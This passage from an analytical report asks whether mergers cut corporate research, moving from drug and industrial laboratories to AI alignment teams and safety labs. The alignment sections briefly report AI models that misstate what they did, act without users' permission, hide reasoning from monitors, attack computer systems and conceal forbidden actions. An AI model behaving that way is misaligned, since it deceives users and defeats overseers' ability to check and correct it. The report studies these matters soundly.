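Pfizer's laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, is a less certain case. Its scientists had discovered Lipitor, a cholesterol drug that became the best-selling medicine in the world. Pfizer gained the laboratory and full control of Lipitor when it bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, and it kept the laboratory open for seven years. In December 2006 Pfizer abandoned torcetrapib, the drug it had hoped would succeed Lipitor, because more patients died with it than without it in a large trial. The next month Pfizer announced that it would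 cut 10,000 jobs and close the Ann Arbor laboratory, which employed about 2,100 people.

The merger probably affected Pfizer's choice to close the Ann Arbor laboratory, but it probably didn't cause the need for cuts. A failed drug and the approaching end of Lipitor's patent would have forced any owner to save money. But an independent Warner-Lambert would have been unlikely to close Ann Arbor, its main laboratory, whereas Pfizer had others. Most studies follow a merger for three or four years, so they would have recorded the laboratory as still open.

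Some Ann Arbor scientists moved to other Pfizer sites, and the University of Michigan bought the buildings in 2009. Pfizer also closed a smaller laboratory nearby that had belonged to Esperion, a start-up it had bought in 2004. Esperion's founder, Roger Newton, started a new company under the old name in 2008 and took over one of the compounds Pfizer had abandoned. US regulators approved it as a cholesterol drug in 2020, 13 years after Pfizer closed the laboratory.

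### DuPont: the cuts came before the merger

DuPont's central laboratory in Wilmington, Delaware, did research for the whole company instead of one division. In the 1930s its chemists invented neoprene, a synthetic rubber, and nylon. Nylon's success encouraged a belief that first-class science would regularly lead to new products that no competitor could copy. By the late 1960s, according to the historian David Hounshell, executives at several companies had begun to doubt this, and DuPont "had no new nylons".

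The laboratory survived for decades after that. Then Trian, an investment fund run by Nelson Peltz, bought a stake in DuPont and campaigned to split up the company and cut its central costs. Trian narrowly failed to win seats on the board in May 2015, but the chief executive left in October. In December the new chief executive announced the merger with Dow and a large cost-cutting programme, which included cutting about 1,700 jobs in Delaware. Within weeks DuPont combined its engineers and what remained of the central laboratory into a smaller organisation. There seems to be no good record of where the chemists went.

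The merger did not take effect until August 2017, more than a year and a half later. A study comparing the company's research before and after that date would count these cuts as pre-merger, and could therefore find that the merger did little harm.

Trian's campaign and the planned merger pushed DuPont in the same direction, so we can't say how much each contributed. DuPont planned to merge with Dow and then split the combined company into three. Richard Nelson argued that basic research suits companies with many products, which implies that a central laboratory is worth less if the businesses are about to separate.

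### Bell Labs: a laboratory that lost its monopoly

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system as a regulated monopoly. Its scientists invented the transistor and founded information theory, the mathematics of how much information a message can carry. *Microsoft Closes SVC* (Lipton, 2014) says the monopoly gave the laboratory enough money to let researchers do whatever they wanted.

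Even so, someone had to defend them. Lipton describes Shen Lin, a mathematician who spent years on the "busy beaver" problem, which asks how long a computer program of a given size can run before it stops. Lin's director, Ron Graham, had to argue with upper management every year to keep him. In 1970 Lin and Brian Kernighan found a fast method for dividing a network into parts with few connections between them. Engineers have used it ever since to lay out computer chips.

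The decline of Bell Labs began with an antitrust suit. To settle it, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984, and with them the guaranteed income that had supported its research. In 1996 AT&T put most of Bell Labs into a new equipment company, Lucent. Lucent's sales collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended in 2000, and in 2006 it merged with the French company Alcatel. Two years later Alcatel-Lucent stopped doing basic physics research, when only a handful of physicists still worked on it. Nokia bought Alcatel-Lucent in 2016 and still runs a laboratory under the Bell name.

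Bell Labs went through two takeovers during its decline, but most of the damage came before them. Many of its scientists had already left for universities and technology companies. Its research had been shrinking for more than twenty years, so someone who looked only at the two years after the Alcatel merger might wrongly blame the merger for ending it.

### What triggered each closure?

| Laboratory | Immediate trigger | Was there a takeover? |
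|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, Beckenham | The buyer had a new research centre of its own | Yes, months before |
| Pfizer, Skokie | The buyer had other laboratories | Yes, months before |
| Pfizer, Ann Arbor | A drug failed and a patent was about to expire | Yes, seven years before |
| DuPont, central laboratory | An investor's campaign to cut costs, then a planned merger and split | Planned but not completed |
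| Bell Labs (shrank, did not close) | Break-up of a monopoly, then falling sales | Yes, but after most of the decline |
| Microsoft, Silicon Valley | Company-wide job cuts under a new chief executive | No; its owner had bought a different business |

A takeover gives the new owner an additional reason to close a laboratory, because it already has another one. This explains the closures at Beckenham and Skokie, and probably why Pfizer chose Ann Arbor as a site to close. It doesn't explain the closure at Microsoft or the long decline of Bell Labs.

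Vardi offers a more general explanation. A technology company that dominates its market can afford research that may not pay off for many years. When it loses that position, research gives way to more urgent needs. Vardi saw this happen at IBM, which reported a quarterly loss of close to $3 billion in October 1992 and got a new chief executive the next year. IBM was not taken over and its laboratories stayed open, but many researchers, including Vardi, left during the 1990s, and the laboratories turned mainly to helping IBM's existing businesses.

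The pattern fits Bell Labs and IBM well. It fits Microsoft less well, because Microsoft was losing ground to phone makers but was still highly profitable. Lipton reports a friend's opinion that no senior manager at Microsoft below the very top could set priorities for investments that would take ten years to mature. If so, the laboratory was vulnerable because nobody with enough authority was defending it the way Graham had defended Lin.

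In nearly all of these cases, the company had a new chief executive or a new owner. This could mean research depends on the personal support of a few people at the top. It could also mean that companies in difficulty tend both to replace their leaders and to cut research.

### Were corporate laboratories disappearing?

The usual story is that large companies have closed most of their research laboratories and are worse off for it. *Dealing with the end of industrial labs* (Physics Today, 2007) summarised a newspaper article saying that almost no laboratories like Bell Labs or Xerox's remained. *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms’ R&D Productivity* (Knott and Vinokurova, 2021), a preliminary draft, tested both claims with data on US companies.

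Knott and Vinokurova used eight editions of a directory of American research laboratories from 1975 to 1997. The directory shows whether each laboratory reported to company headquarters or to a division, and they counted those that reported to headquarters as corporate laboratories. Among listed companies that did R&D, the share with a corporate laboratory rose from about 15% in 1975 to 35% in 1995, then dipped slightly in 1997. *The Report of Corporate Research Labs’ Death Was an Exaggeration*, an undated conference abstract from the same project, extends the data back to 1921 and reports that laboratories also grew larger.

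Knott and Vinokurova then asked whether a laboratory made a company's R&D more productive. In their model, a company's revenue depends on its capital K, labour L and research spending R, along with advertising and what it learns from others:

revenue = Kᵃ × Lᵇ × Rᶜ × (the other inputs, each with its own exponent).

The exponent c measures R&D productivity as the percentage by which revenue rises when R&D rises by 1% and nothing else changes. Its average was about 0.114.

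In a simple comparison, companies with a laboratory had slightly higher productivity two to four years later. But this advantage disappeared when Knott and Vinokurova compared each company with itself over time, so something else about these companies probably explained it. When they matched companies with and without a laboratory on size, age, research spending and patents, productivity was 0.004 lower in those with a laboratory, or 3.5% of the average, though this difference was only marginally significant.

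That is a very small effect. If a company with $1 billion in revenue increases its R&D by 10%, a productivity of 0.114 implies about $10.9 million in extra revenue, and 0.110 implies about $10.5 million. The conference abstract gives a larger penalty of 4.7–11%. Another abstract from the project, *The Impact of Industrial Research Labs on Firms’ R&D Productivity*, gives 4.3% and describes case studies of matched pairs of companies in three industries. In each pair, the less productive company had a laboratory in some way cut off from the rest of the business.

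These results are a good reason to doubt that every closed laboratory was valuable, but they are weaker evidence about places like Bell Labs. In the 1997 data, the average company with a corporate laboratory had half the revenue of a company without one and was 17 years old, compared with 29. It also spent more than twice as much on R&D relative to its assets. This sounds more like a young technology company than like AT&T. If a small company has no divisions, its only laboratory must report to headquarters, so the growing number of corporate laboratories may partly reflect the growing number of listed start-ups.

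The productivity measure also leaves out much of what long-horizon research is supposed to provide. It counts only the company's own revenue, so Microsoft would get no credit for Apple's use of differential privacy. Knott and Vinokurova also looked for effects only up to five years later, while differential privacy took about ten years to reach widely used products.

The number of laboratories can rise while the amount of science falls, because a laboratory that turned to applied work would still appear in a directory. Companies published fewer scientific papers between the 1980s and the 2000s, and NBER's *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* says that many leading US companies either closed their laboratories or turned them towards applied work. IBM's laboratory stayed open, but it had changed substantially since Vardi joined.

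The directories also stop before most of the closures described here. Membership of the Industrial Research Institute, an association of company research managers, began to fall in the mid-1980s, and more companies left in 2007 than in any other year. Knott and Vinokurova don't treat this as good evidence of closures, because the association had broadened its purpose and membership no longer showed that a company had a laboratory. But the number of laboratories could still have fallen after 1997.

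### The laboratories nobody writes about

A list of famous closures can't show how much a takeover raises the risk of closure, because it leaves out the laboratories that stayed open. Suppose that over ten years 200 laboratories are taken over and 40 of them close, while 800 are not taken over and 80 of them close. A takeover then doubles the risk of closure, from 10% to 20%. But two-thirds of the closed laboratories were never taken over, so someone who studied only closures might conclude that takeovers hardly matter. Someone who studied only the 40 closures after takeovers would miss the 160 laboratories that were taken over and stayed open.

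When Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert, it acquired a laboratory in La Jolla, California, as well as the one in Ann Arbor. Pfizer kept La Jolla, whose scientists went on to develop crizotinib, a lung cancer drug that US regulators approved in 2011. The Swiss company Roche took full control of the biotechnology company Genentech in 2009 and left its early research as a separate organisation. Journalists have less to report when a laboratory carries on as before than when it closes.

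The closures that attract attention are also unrepresentative, because they are mostly of laboratories known for great discoveries, such as the transistor at Bell Labs and Lipitor at Ann Arbor. Those discoveries don't show that the laboratories were about to make more. A company that closes a laboratory with no successes may lose just as much future research, or may save money on work that would never have succeeded, but few outsiders will notice either way.

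The directories that Knott and Vinokurova used list each laboratory's owner, director, staff and fields of research, edition by edition. An economist could use them to follow all the laboratories that changed hands between 1975 and 1997, including the obscure ones, and check whether they closed more often than similar laboratories that kept their owners. Knott and Vinokurova's draft doesn't answer this question, because it compares companies with and without laboratories.

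## How closely does alignment research resemble the research that mergers cut?

A drug company employs chemists to look for compounds that might become drugs in ten years, and other people to run the trials that regulators require before it can sell a drug. An owner who needs to save money this year can cut the chemists more easily than the trials. Alignment research inside AI companies divides in a similar way. Some of it is training and testing the model that the company is about to sell, and some is preparation for much more capable systems that nobody has built yet.

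### Tests that can stop a release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled the release in September because the model did badly on alignment tests. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

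So not all alignment research earns its owner little. The value of a test like this depends on how much a bad release would cost the company. Suppose a release brings in 100, and there is a 30% chance that the model behaves badly and costs the company 200 in lawsuits and lost customers. Without a test, the company releases the model and expects to make 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 40. With a reliable test, it releases the model only if it behaves well and expects to make 0.7 × 100 = 70, so the test is worth 30.

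If a badly behaved model costs the company only 80, however, the company still makes 20 by releasing it. It would release the model whatever the test showed, so the test is worth nothing to it, no matter how much the model harms other people. The commercial value of alignment tests therefore depends a good deal on customers, courts and governments.

The US government has begun to apply some pressure. Under an accord with the White House, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that they promised minimum standards by the end of January for internal controls meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. But the pledges are voluntary,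 and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep all these promises with a small monitoring team and no long-horizon research.

Alignment researchers also help to make the product. *Alignment*, the web page of Anthropic's alignment team, describes work on the methods and data used to train the company's model, Claude, and on the character Claude should have. Outside companies may have something to sell, too. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks about buying or working with Goodfire, a start-up that studies what goes on inside AI models. The talks suggest that at least one large AI company thinks such research might be worth paying for.

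### Research for systems that don't exist yet

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), evhub, an Anthropic researcher, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. If this is right, a company could stop working on how to align future models, and its customers would hardly notice for years.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on an especially slow version of the problem. Some failures are too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, then 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of finding nothing. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how ARC hopes to get round this:

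1. Watch the model during training and detect structure as it forms.
2. Use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of how the model will behave, including how likely it is to fail catastrophically.
3. Train the model to lower that estimate.

If this worked, people could estimate how common catastrophic failures are without seeing one. But Winer calls it a "hoped-for pipeline", and several of its parts are still open technical problems. It is hard to see what a company could charge for it today.

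Speculative alignment research has turned into a product before. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system from human judgements. A person compares two attempts at a task, A and B, and a second model learns to give each attempt a score r, so that

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 2 points more than B, for example, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Researchers then train the AI system to get high scores. In 2017 a simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way from about 900 comparisons. By early 2022 OpenAI had used the method on language models, and people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of one more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with the same method, that November.

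That took a little over five years, and both OpenAI and its competitors, who could read the paper, earned a great deal from it. But it is a single case that people remember because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the alignment projects from 2017 that produced nothing useful.

### Comparing the features

*How soon the research is useful.* A new drug often takes ten years or more to get from discovery to patients, and corporate science can take about as long to become useful. An alignment test of a new model is useful within weeks. Nobody knows how long work like ARC's will take to become useful, but it has a deadline that most drug research doesn't have. Patients lose five years of benefit if an arthritis drug arrives five years late, but a method for checking very capable AI systems that arrives five years after companies start to use them may miss the period when people need it most.

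*Appropriability.* A drug company can keep most of the profit from a discovery until the patent expires. An AI company can keep its test results and training data to itself, but it can't easily charge others for a published method, or for a catastrophe that didn't happen. Delay and leakage also multiply each other. If research will be worth V to the world in t years, the owner keeps a share s, and each year's wait multiplies the value by d, then the research is worth

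s × dᵗ × V

to its owner today. Take d = 0.8, and a test that will be worth 10 in six months, of which the company keeps 90%. The company values it at 8.0. A method that will be worth 100 in ten years, of which the company keeps a tenth, is worth only 1.1 to it. (These numbers are invented.)

*Overlap.* Two AI developers almost certainly study many of the same alignment problems, because their models are built in similar ways. The large drug mergers reduced patents most where the two companies worked on the same technology, so this overlap is a reason for concern if two AI developers merge. But an AI developer has little motive for a killer acquisition, since an alignment method doesn't take sales from another product. The nearest equivalent is a test that delays a release, and a developer can drop its own tests without buying another company.

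*Staff mobility.* Inventors at acquired drug companies often leave, and alignment researchers seem to move easily even without a takeover. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month to do similar work. Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in February 2026. Their skills are scarce, and several rich companies want them. But only a few companies can give researchers the access they need to experiment on the newest models, so a researcher who moves to a university may have to change subject. The people who lost their jobs at Microsoft's Silicon Valley laboratory had a similar difficulty.

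The two kinds of alignment research differ most in their value to current products. Tests and training methods affect what the company can sell this year, while research on future systems mostly does not.

| | Drug research | Corporate science | Alignment work on current models | Alignment research for future systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to payoff | Often ten years or more | Often about ten years | Weeks or months | Unknown, but with a deadline |
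| Share of the value the owner keeps | Large until the patent expires | Small | Large for its own tests, small for published methods | Very small |
| Overlap between merging companies | High if they treat the same diseases | Depends on their fields | High between AI developers | High in the problems, lower in the methods |
| Where staff can go | Other drug companies, universities | Universities, other companies | Other AI developers | Other AI developers, nonprofits, universities |
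| Value to current products | High for late trials, low for discovery | Low | High | Low |

Alignment research for future AI systems looks a lot like the corporate science that US companies were already giving up in the 1990s. Work on current models is closer to a drug company's late trials. An important difference is that US law forbids selling an untested drug, while the White House accord on AI doesn't prohibit anything.

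### Two teams that changed course without a merger

A team can move from one kind of work to the other. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside a language model when it produces an answer. The team used to aim mainly for a complete account of the model's mechanisms, by breaking the model into parts that people can understand. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

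Lindsey gives scientific reasons. One is that the main way people check AI systems, reading their answers and written reasoning, is getting less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. Lindsey also writes that researchers have struggled to get a complete account of a model but have had more success translating its internal activity into text.

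Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can solve directly, using experiments to check its progress.

If someone had bought Anthropic at the end of 2025, this change would have looked like a clear case of an impatient new owner cutting long-term research. But no one bought it, and a second team at another company reached much the same view. The reasons given may not fully explain the change, because researchers under commercial pressure could sincerely find good scientific grounds for doing what the company needs.

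### xAI after SpaceX bought it

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, on 2 February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that six of Musk's eleven co-founders at xAI had left by 11 February, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. The Next Web (2026) reported that the last had left by late March. So four of the eleven left in roughly the year and a half before the deal, and seven in the eight weeks after it.

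Others followed, and Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, counts more than 50 researchers and engineers who left after the purchase, some by choice and some through dismissal. The buyer also brought in its own managers. An engineer from SpaceX's satellite internet business took over the team whose experts help to train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

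The wave of exits from xAI soon after the merger fits the studies of acquired companies, but there are several other explanations. Musk said that the reorganisation was meant to improve "speed of execution" (Curry, 2026, *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*), and in March he admitted that xAI "wasn't built right" and needed rebuilding (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). Grok was behind its competitors. Some of those who left also used money from the merger to start their own companies, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

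Safety staff had started leaving before the deal, and three of them, including the head of product safety, had announced their departures by early January. Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok, later sued xAI and SpaceX, claiming that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported the lawsuit, but no court had ruled on its allegations. Kim had left in September 2025, according to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting.

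Two former employees told The Verge that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and wanted the model less restricted. One called safety "a dead org at xAI". TechCrunch's *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* notes that at least one of the two had left before the February departures, so that person's account may describe the company before SpaceX owned it. After the purchase, Musk divided xAI into four main groups. One was for the chatbot and voice technology (Oreskovic, 2026), and reportedly none was for safety. Musk responded to the criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job (MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety*, 2026).

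If Musk did dislike safety work, he had as much power to act on that in 2025 as in 2026, because he already controlled both companies. The deal changed who funded xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as owing billions of dollars and earning little, so without SpaceX it might have had to cut more. Duplicated research can't explain the cuts, because SpaceX had no chatbot laboratory of its own. The cuts also reached product teams. The company later laid off about 60 people from the team behind Grok's image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

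### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google combined its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. It had owned DeepMind since 2014, so this merger also brought no change of owner. Both laboratories were developing large language models and employed people who worked on safety, so Google had plenty of duplicated work it could have cut.

The alignment team grew anyway, by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 as of August, according to its leaders. That made it about 1.9 times as large as at the start of 2023. Google also moved other teams working on responsible AI into the merged laboratory, saying this would bring them closer to where it builds its models.

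This is the best evidence so far that alignment research can survive the merger of two overlapping laboratories. But it is weak evidence of the merger's effect, because ChatGPT had just set off a race in which AI companies were hiring all kinds of researchers. The team might have grown as fast, or faster, inside an independent DeepMind. We also don't know how much of the growth went into long-horizon work. Counting published papers wouldn't tell us, because the Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some of its generative AI research for competitive reasons.

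### OpenAI's safety teams

Nobody has bought OpenAI, yet it has repeatedly reorganised the people who work on safety.

| Team | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people | OpenAI announced it in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, after both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI | It ended in October 2024, when its leader resigned |
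| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission of making such AI benefit everyone | OpenAI created it in September 2024 and had disbanded it by February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and design safeguards | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke it up in July 2026; OpenAI denies this |

The work of OpenAI's Superalignment team most closely resembles the research that mergers are supposed to endanger. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, but Fortune later reported, citing people who knew the team, that it never received that much. Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". So a company can create a long-horizon alignment team, promise it a fixed share of resources and close it within a year under the same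 chief executive.

The other teams are weaker examples. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes seven people whose job was to promote the company's mission, and says they moved to other teams. The AGI Readiness team gave advice. It is probably a mistake to count these teams as two more lost alignment laboratories.

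The dispute about OpenAI's Preparedness team is partly about words, since both sides seem to agree that separate people now handle separate risks but disagree about whether those people are still one team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) followed the Financial Times in reporting that different senior staff had taken over different areas, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for each kind of risk all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its own story, saying that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of self-improving AI.

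### One safety team, or safety staff everywhere?

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, justified the reorganisation to employees by saying that safety work should influence decisions about models and products earlier. The Next Web explains his reasoning that safety work would otherwise be a final checkpoint before launch, when changes are expensive. A central team can also end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. Risk assessors who sit next to the engineers know more about the system, and The Next Web notes that many security departments have made this change and considered it an improvement.

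Critics reply that safety staff who report to the head of research have less power to delay that person's models. Outsiders also know whom to hold responsible when one named team decides whether to delay a model. If several people in different places share that decision, each may see only part of the risk.

Later events slightly favour OpenAI. In August it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its Astra model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. In September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions came after the July reorganisation, so the new structure did not stop safety staff from delaying a product. Critics might point out that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves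 Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026), although Jain had given the Journal an interview.

Both decisions were about models that OpenAI was preparing to release, where one would expect spreading the staff across product groups to work best. An alignment researcher who joins a product group will spend more time on that group's next product. The arrangement looks much riskier for research with no current use, because no product group needs it and there may be no manager left whose job is to defend it.

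### How much can so few cases show?

We can't infer from these two mergers what an outside buyer would do, because Musk controlled xAI before and after its sale, and Google already owned both of the laboratories it merged. The mergers differ in almost every other way, including overlap, debt and how the company's leader felt about safety, so we can't say which difference explains why the alignment team grew at one company while safety staff left the other.

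Reorganisations are also common enough to mislead. OpenAI made at least four changes to its safety teams in the 41 months from July 2023 to December 2026, leaving out the disputed one. If such changes came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any twelve months would be

1 − e^(−12 × 4/41) = 0.69.

Suppose a buyer had taken over OpenAI at some random point in those years and changed nothing. There would have been a roughly 70% chance of a reorganisation within a year, and many people would have blamed the buyer. OpenAI may reorganise unusually often, so this figure doesn't apply to other companies. But in the same month that xAI's founders were leaving, safety researchers also publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*), though no one had bought either company.

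These cases show that an AI company can lose a long-horizon alignment team without a merger, and that an alignment team can grow after one. They don't provide a usable estimate of how much a merger changes the odds of either outcome. A purchase of Goodfire by OpenAI would be a more useful case, because OpenAI already has researchers working on similar problems, but one more case would still not be enough for an estimate.

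## What do the studies predict for an alignment team whose company is bought?

No published study seems to follow an alignment team through a takeover. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that there were no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It drew instead on economic principles and on other industries, such as aviation, where early airlines cut corners on safety when profit margins were thin. The predictions here rest on the same kind of analogy, mostly with drug companies, so some of them will probably be wrong.

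Each prediction compares the team after the deal with what it would have been without the deal. AI is growing fast, so a team might double in size after a takeover when it would otherwise have tripled.

### Alignment results don't take sales from each other

Cannibalisation, the usual reason for a merged company to cut research, hardly applies to published alignment results. If two companies both find a way to detect hidden goals in a model, neither takes customers from the other by doing so.

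This changes the result of the two-lab model. Suppose each company's team has a probability p of finding a useful method and spends 90p² on looking for it. Whoever finds the method publishes it, both companies gain 60, and a second discovery adds nothing (all these numbers are invented). The first company then expects

60(1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)) − 90p₁².

Each company chooses p = 0.25, partly because it hopes the other will do the work, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.44. If one owner buys both companies and gains 120 from the method, it chooses p = 0.40 for each team. The chance of success rises to 0.64, and total spending rises from 11 to 29. In *Horizontal Mergers and Innovation*, Jullien and Lefouili (2018) count such spillovers among their reasons for rejecting a general presumption that mergers harm innovation. Baker McKenzie and Compass Lexecon, which sponsored Denicolò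 and Polo's project, also supported this paper.

The gain depends on the 120, which assumes that the merged company uses the method in both of its AI models. If it drops one model, it may need the method only once and gain 60. It would then fund each team for a 0.25 chance of success, as the separate companies did. If it instead combined the teams and kept the total budget at 11, the single team would have only a 0.35 chance of success, even before allowing for the possibility that its approach is wrong.

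### Two frontier AI companies merge

The main risk here is that a single head of research may see no need for two teams on the same problem and cut the duplicate work.

The number of separate approaches will probably fall. *The road not taken* (Letina) finds that a merger reduces both the variety of research projects and the duplication among them. In its model, only one of very many possible projects will succeed, which is a fair description of research on aligning future systems. Confidence in this prediction is moderate, because the theory is fairly consistent but nobody has measured the effect at AI companies.

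Total alignment effort is harder to predict. After large drug mergers, research spending was about 5–20% lower than at comparable companies, and it fell most where the two companies' technologies overlapped. Alignment effort could fall by a similar amount, but confidence in this is low. The two-lab model suggests the opposite, and Google's alignment team grew after the company combined its two AI laboratories.

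Alignment spending could also rise for another reason. *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios* (Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, 2019) finds that competing companies put too much into the more profitable of two research projects, and that a merged company moves money towards the less profitable one. If the profitable project is the next AI model and the other is alignment, two companies that no longer race each other could spend more on alignment. But in the paper's economic model the winner of either project earns something, and some alignment research may earn its owner almost nothing.

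Writers on AI policy make a similar argument about racing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a "race to the bottom" in which companies sacrifice safety for the next product.

The entrepreneur Konwinski (2026) objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the best models, the largest computing clusters and many of the most talented researchers are already gathering in a few closed laboratories. Universities can barely get access to systems built on their own research. A merger would leave alignment researchers with one fewer employer that has a frontier model to study.

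Competition can also increase some kinds of safety work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several companies that build products on one provider's language model. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot that might give customers unqualified legal advice. An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/n^β,

where n is the amount of safety training data and the second term is the cost of accidents. With β = 0.5, four times as much data halves that cost. An agency with fewer accidents can take customers from the others, so competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If AI developers compete on reliability in the same way, a merger would weaken this motive. The model covers everyday errors, though, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

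None of these studies measured what a merger does to alignment research. The argument about racing also supports cooperation more than it supports a merger. In the two-lab example, an agreement that each team will aim for 0.40 gives the same 0.64 chance of success and keeps both teams. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. Lawfare notes that fear of antitrust enforcement can deter such cooperation, even though not all of it is anti-competitive.

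### A large technology company buys an AI developer

A buyer with no AI laboratory of its own has little duplicate work to remove, so the main risk is losing staff. Estimates from studies of inventors range from 5 to 19 additional departures per 100 people. For an alignment team, the upper half of that range seems more likely, because other AI developers want the same people. Confidence is moderate. The increase is fairly consistent across studies, but departures fell where inventors had few other employers to go to.

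Cost cutting comes second, and it matters most if the buyer has borrowed heavily or promised investors savings. Cuts would probably affect research on future systems first. Start-ups bought by companies after 1996 published about a third fewer papers in the three years after the purchase, while their patenting held steady. An alignment team might similarly publish up to a third less on future systems while it continues testing current models. Confidence in this prediction is low because the start-up study had no comparison group.

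Everyday safety work might even increase. In Tsoy's model, the provider may invest too little in safety because the companies that use its AI get part of the benefit without fully paying for it. A technology company that bought the developer and used its AI in its own products would keep that benefit and also bear the cost of accidents.

If the buyer already has an alignment team, the risk of losing duplicate work comes on top of all this.

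### A large company buys a small safety lab

The main risk is again the loss of staff, and a small lab would probably lose a larger share. In one study, about a third of a start-up's staff left within a year of a purchase, and in another, only 45% stayed for three years. We have moderate confidence that a safety lab would see similar losses. A lab of 20 people would then lose about seven in the first year and perhaps eleven by the end of the third.

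The people who stay after a purchase may work on something else. Haize Labs, founded in 2024, did red teaming (attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses) and built safeguards with frontier AI companies. Beacon, a Toronto company that owns 45 software businesses, bought it in September 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that the team became Beacon's applied AI research group, and that its chief executive now leads work on the AI system Beacon uses across its companies. Beacon's customers, which range "from campgrounds to construction companies", may well benefit, but a group that once tested the most capable models now works mainly for its owner's software businesses. Confidence that other buyers would redirect a lab this way is moderate.

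A company is much less likely to buy a lab to stop its work. Only about 5–7% of drug acquisitions seem to be of this kind, and the motive was that the acquired company had a product that competed with the buyer's, which a safety lab rarely has. The exception might be a lab whose published tests embarrass the buyer or delay its releases.

The prospect of being bought could also help new safety labs raise money. In the model in *Acquisitions, Innovation and the Entrenchment of Monopoly* (2026), that prospect always encourages innovation at first, but repeated acquisitions can eventually strengthen the dominant company so much that innovation falls.

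### An illustration with 100 researchers

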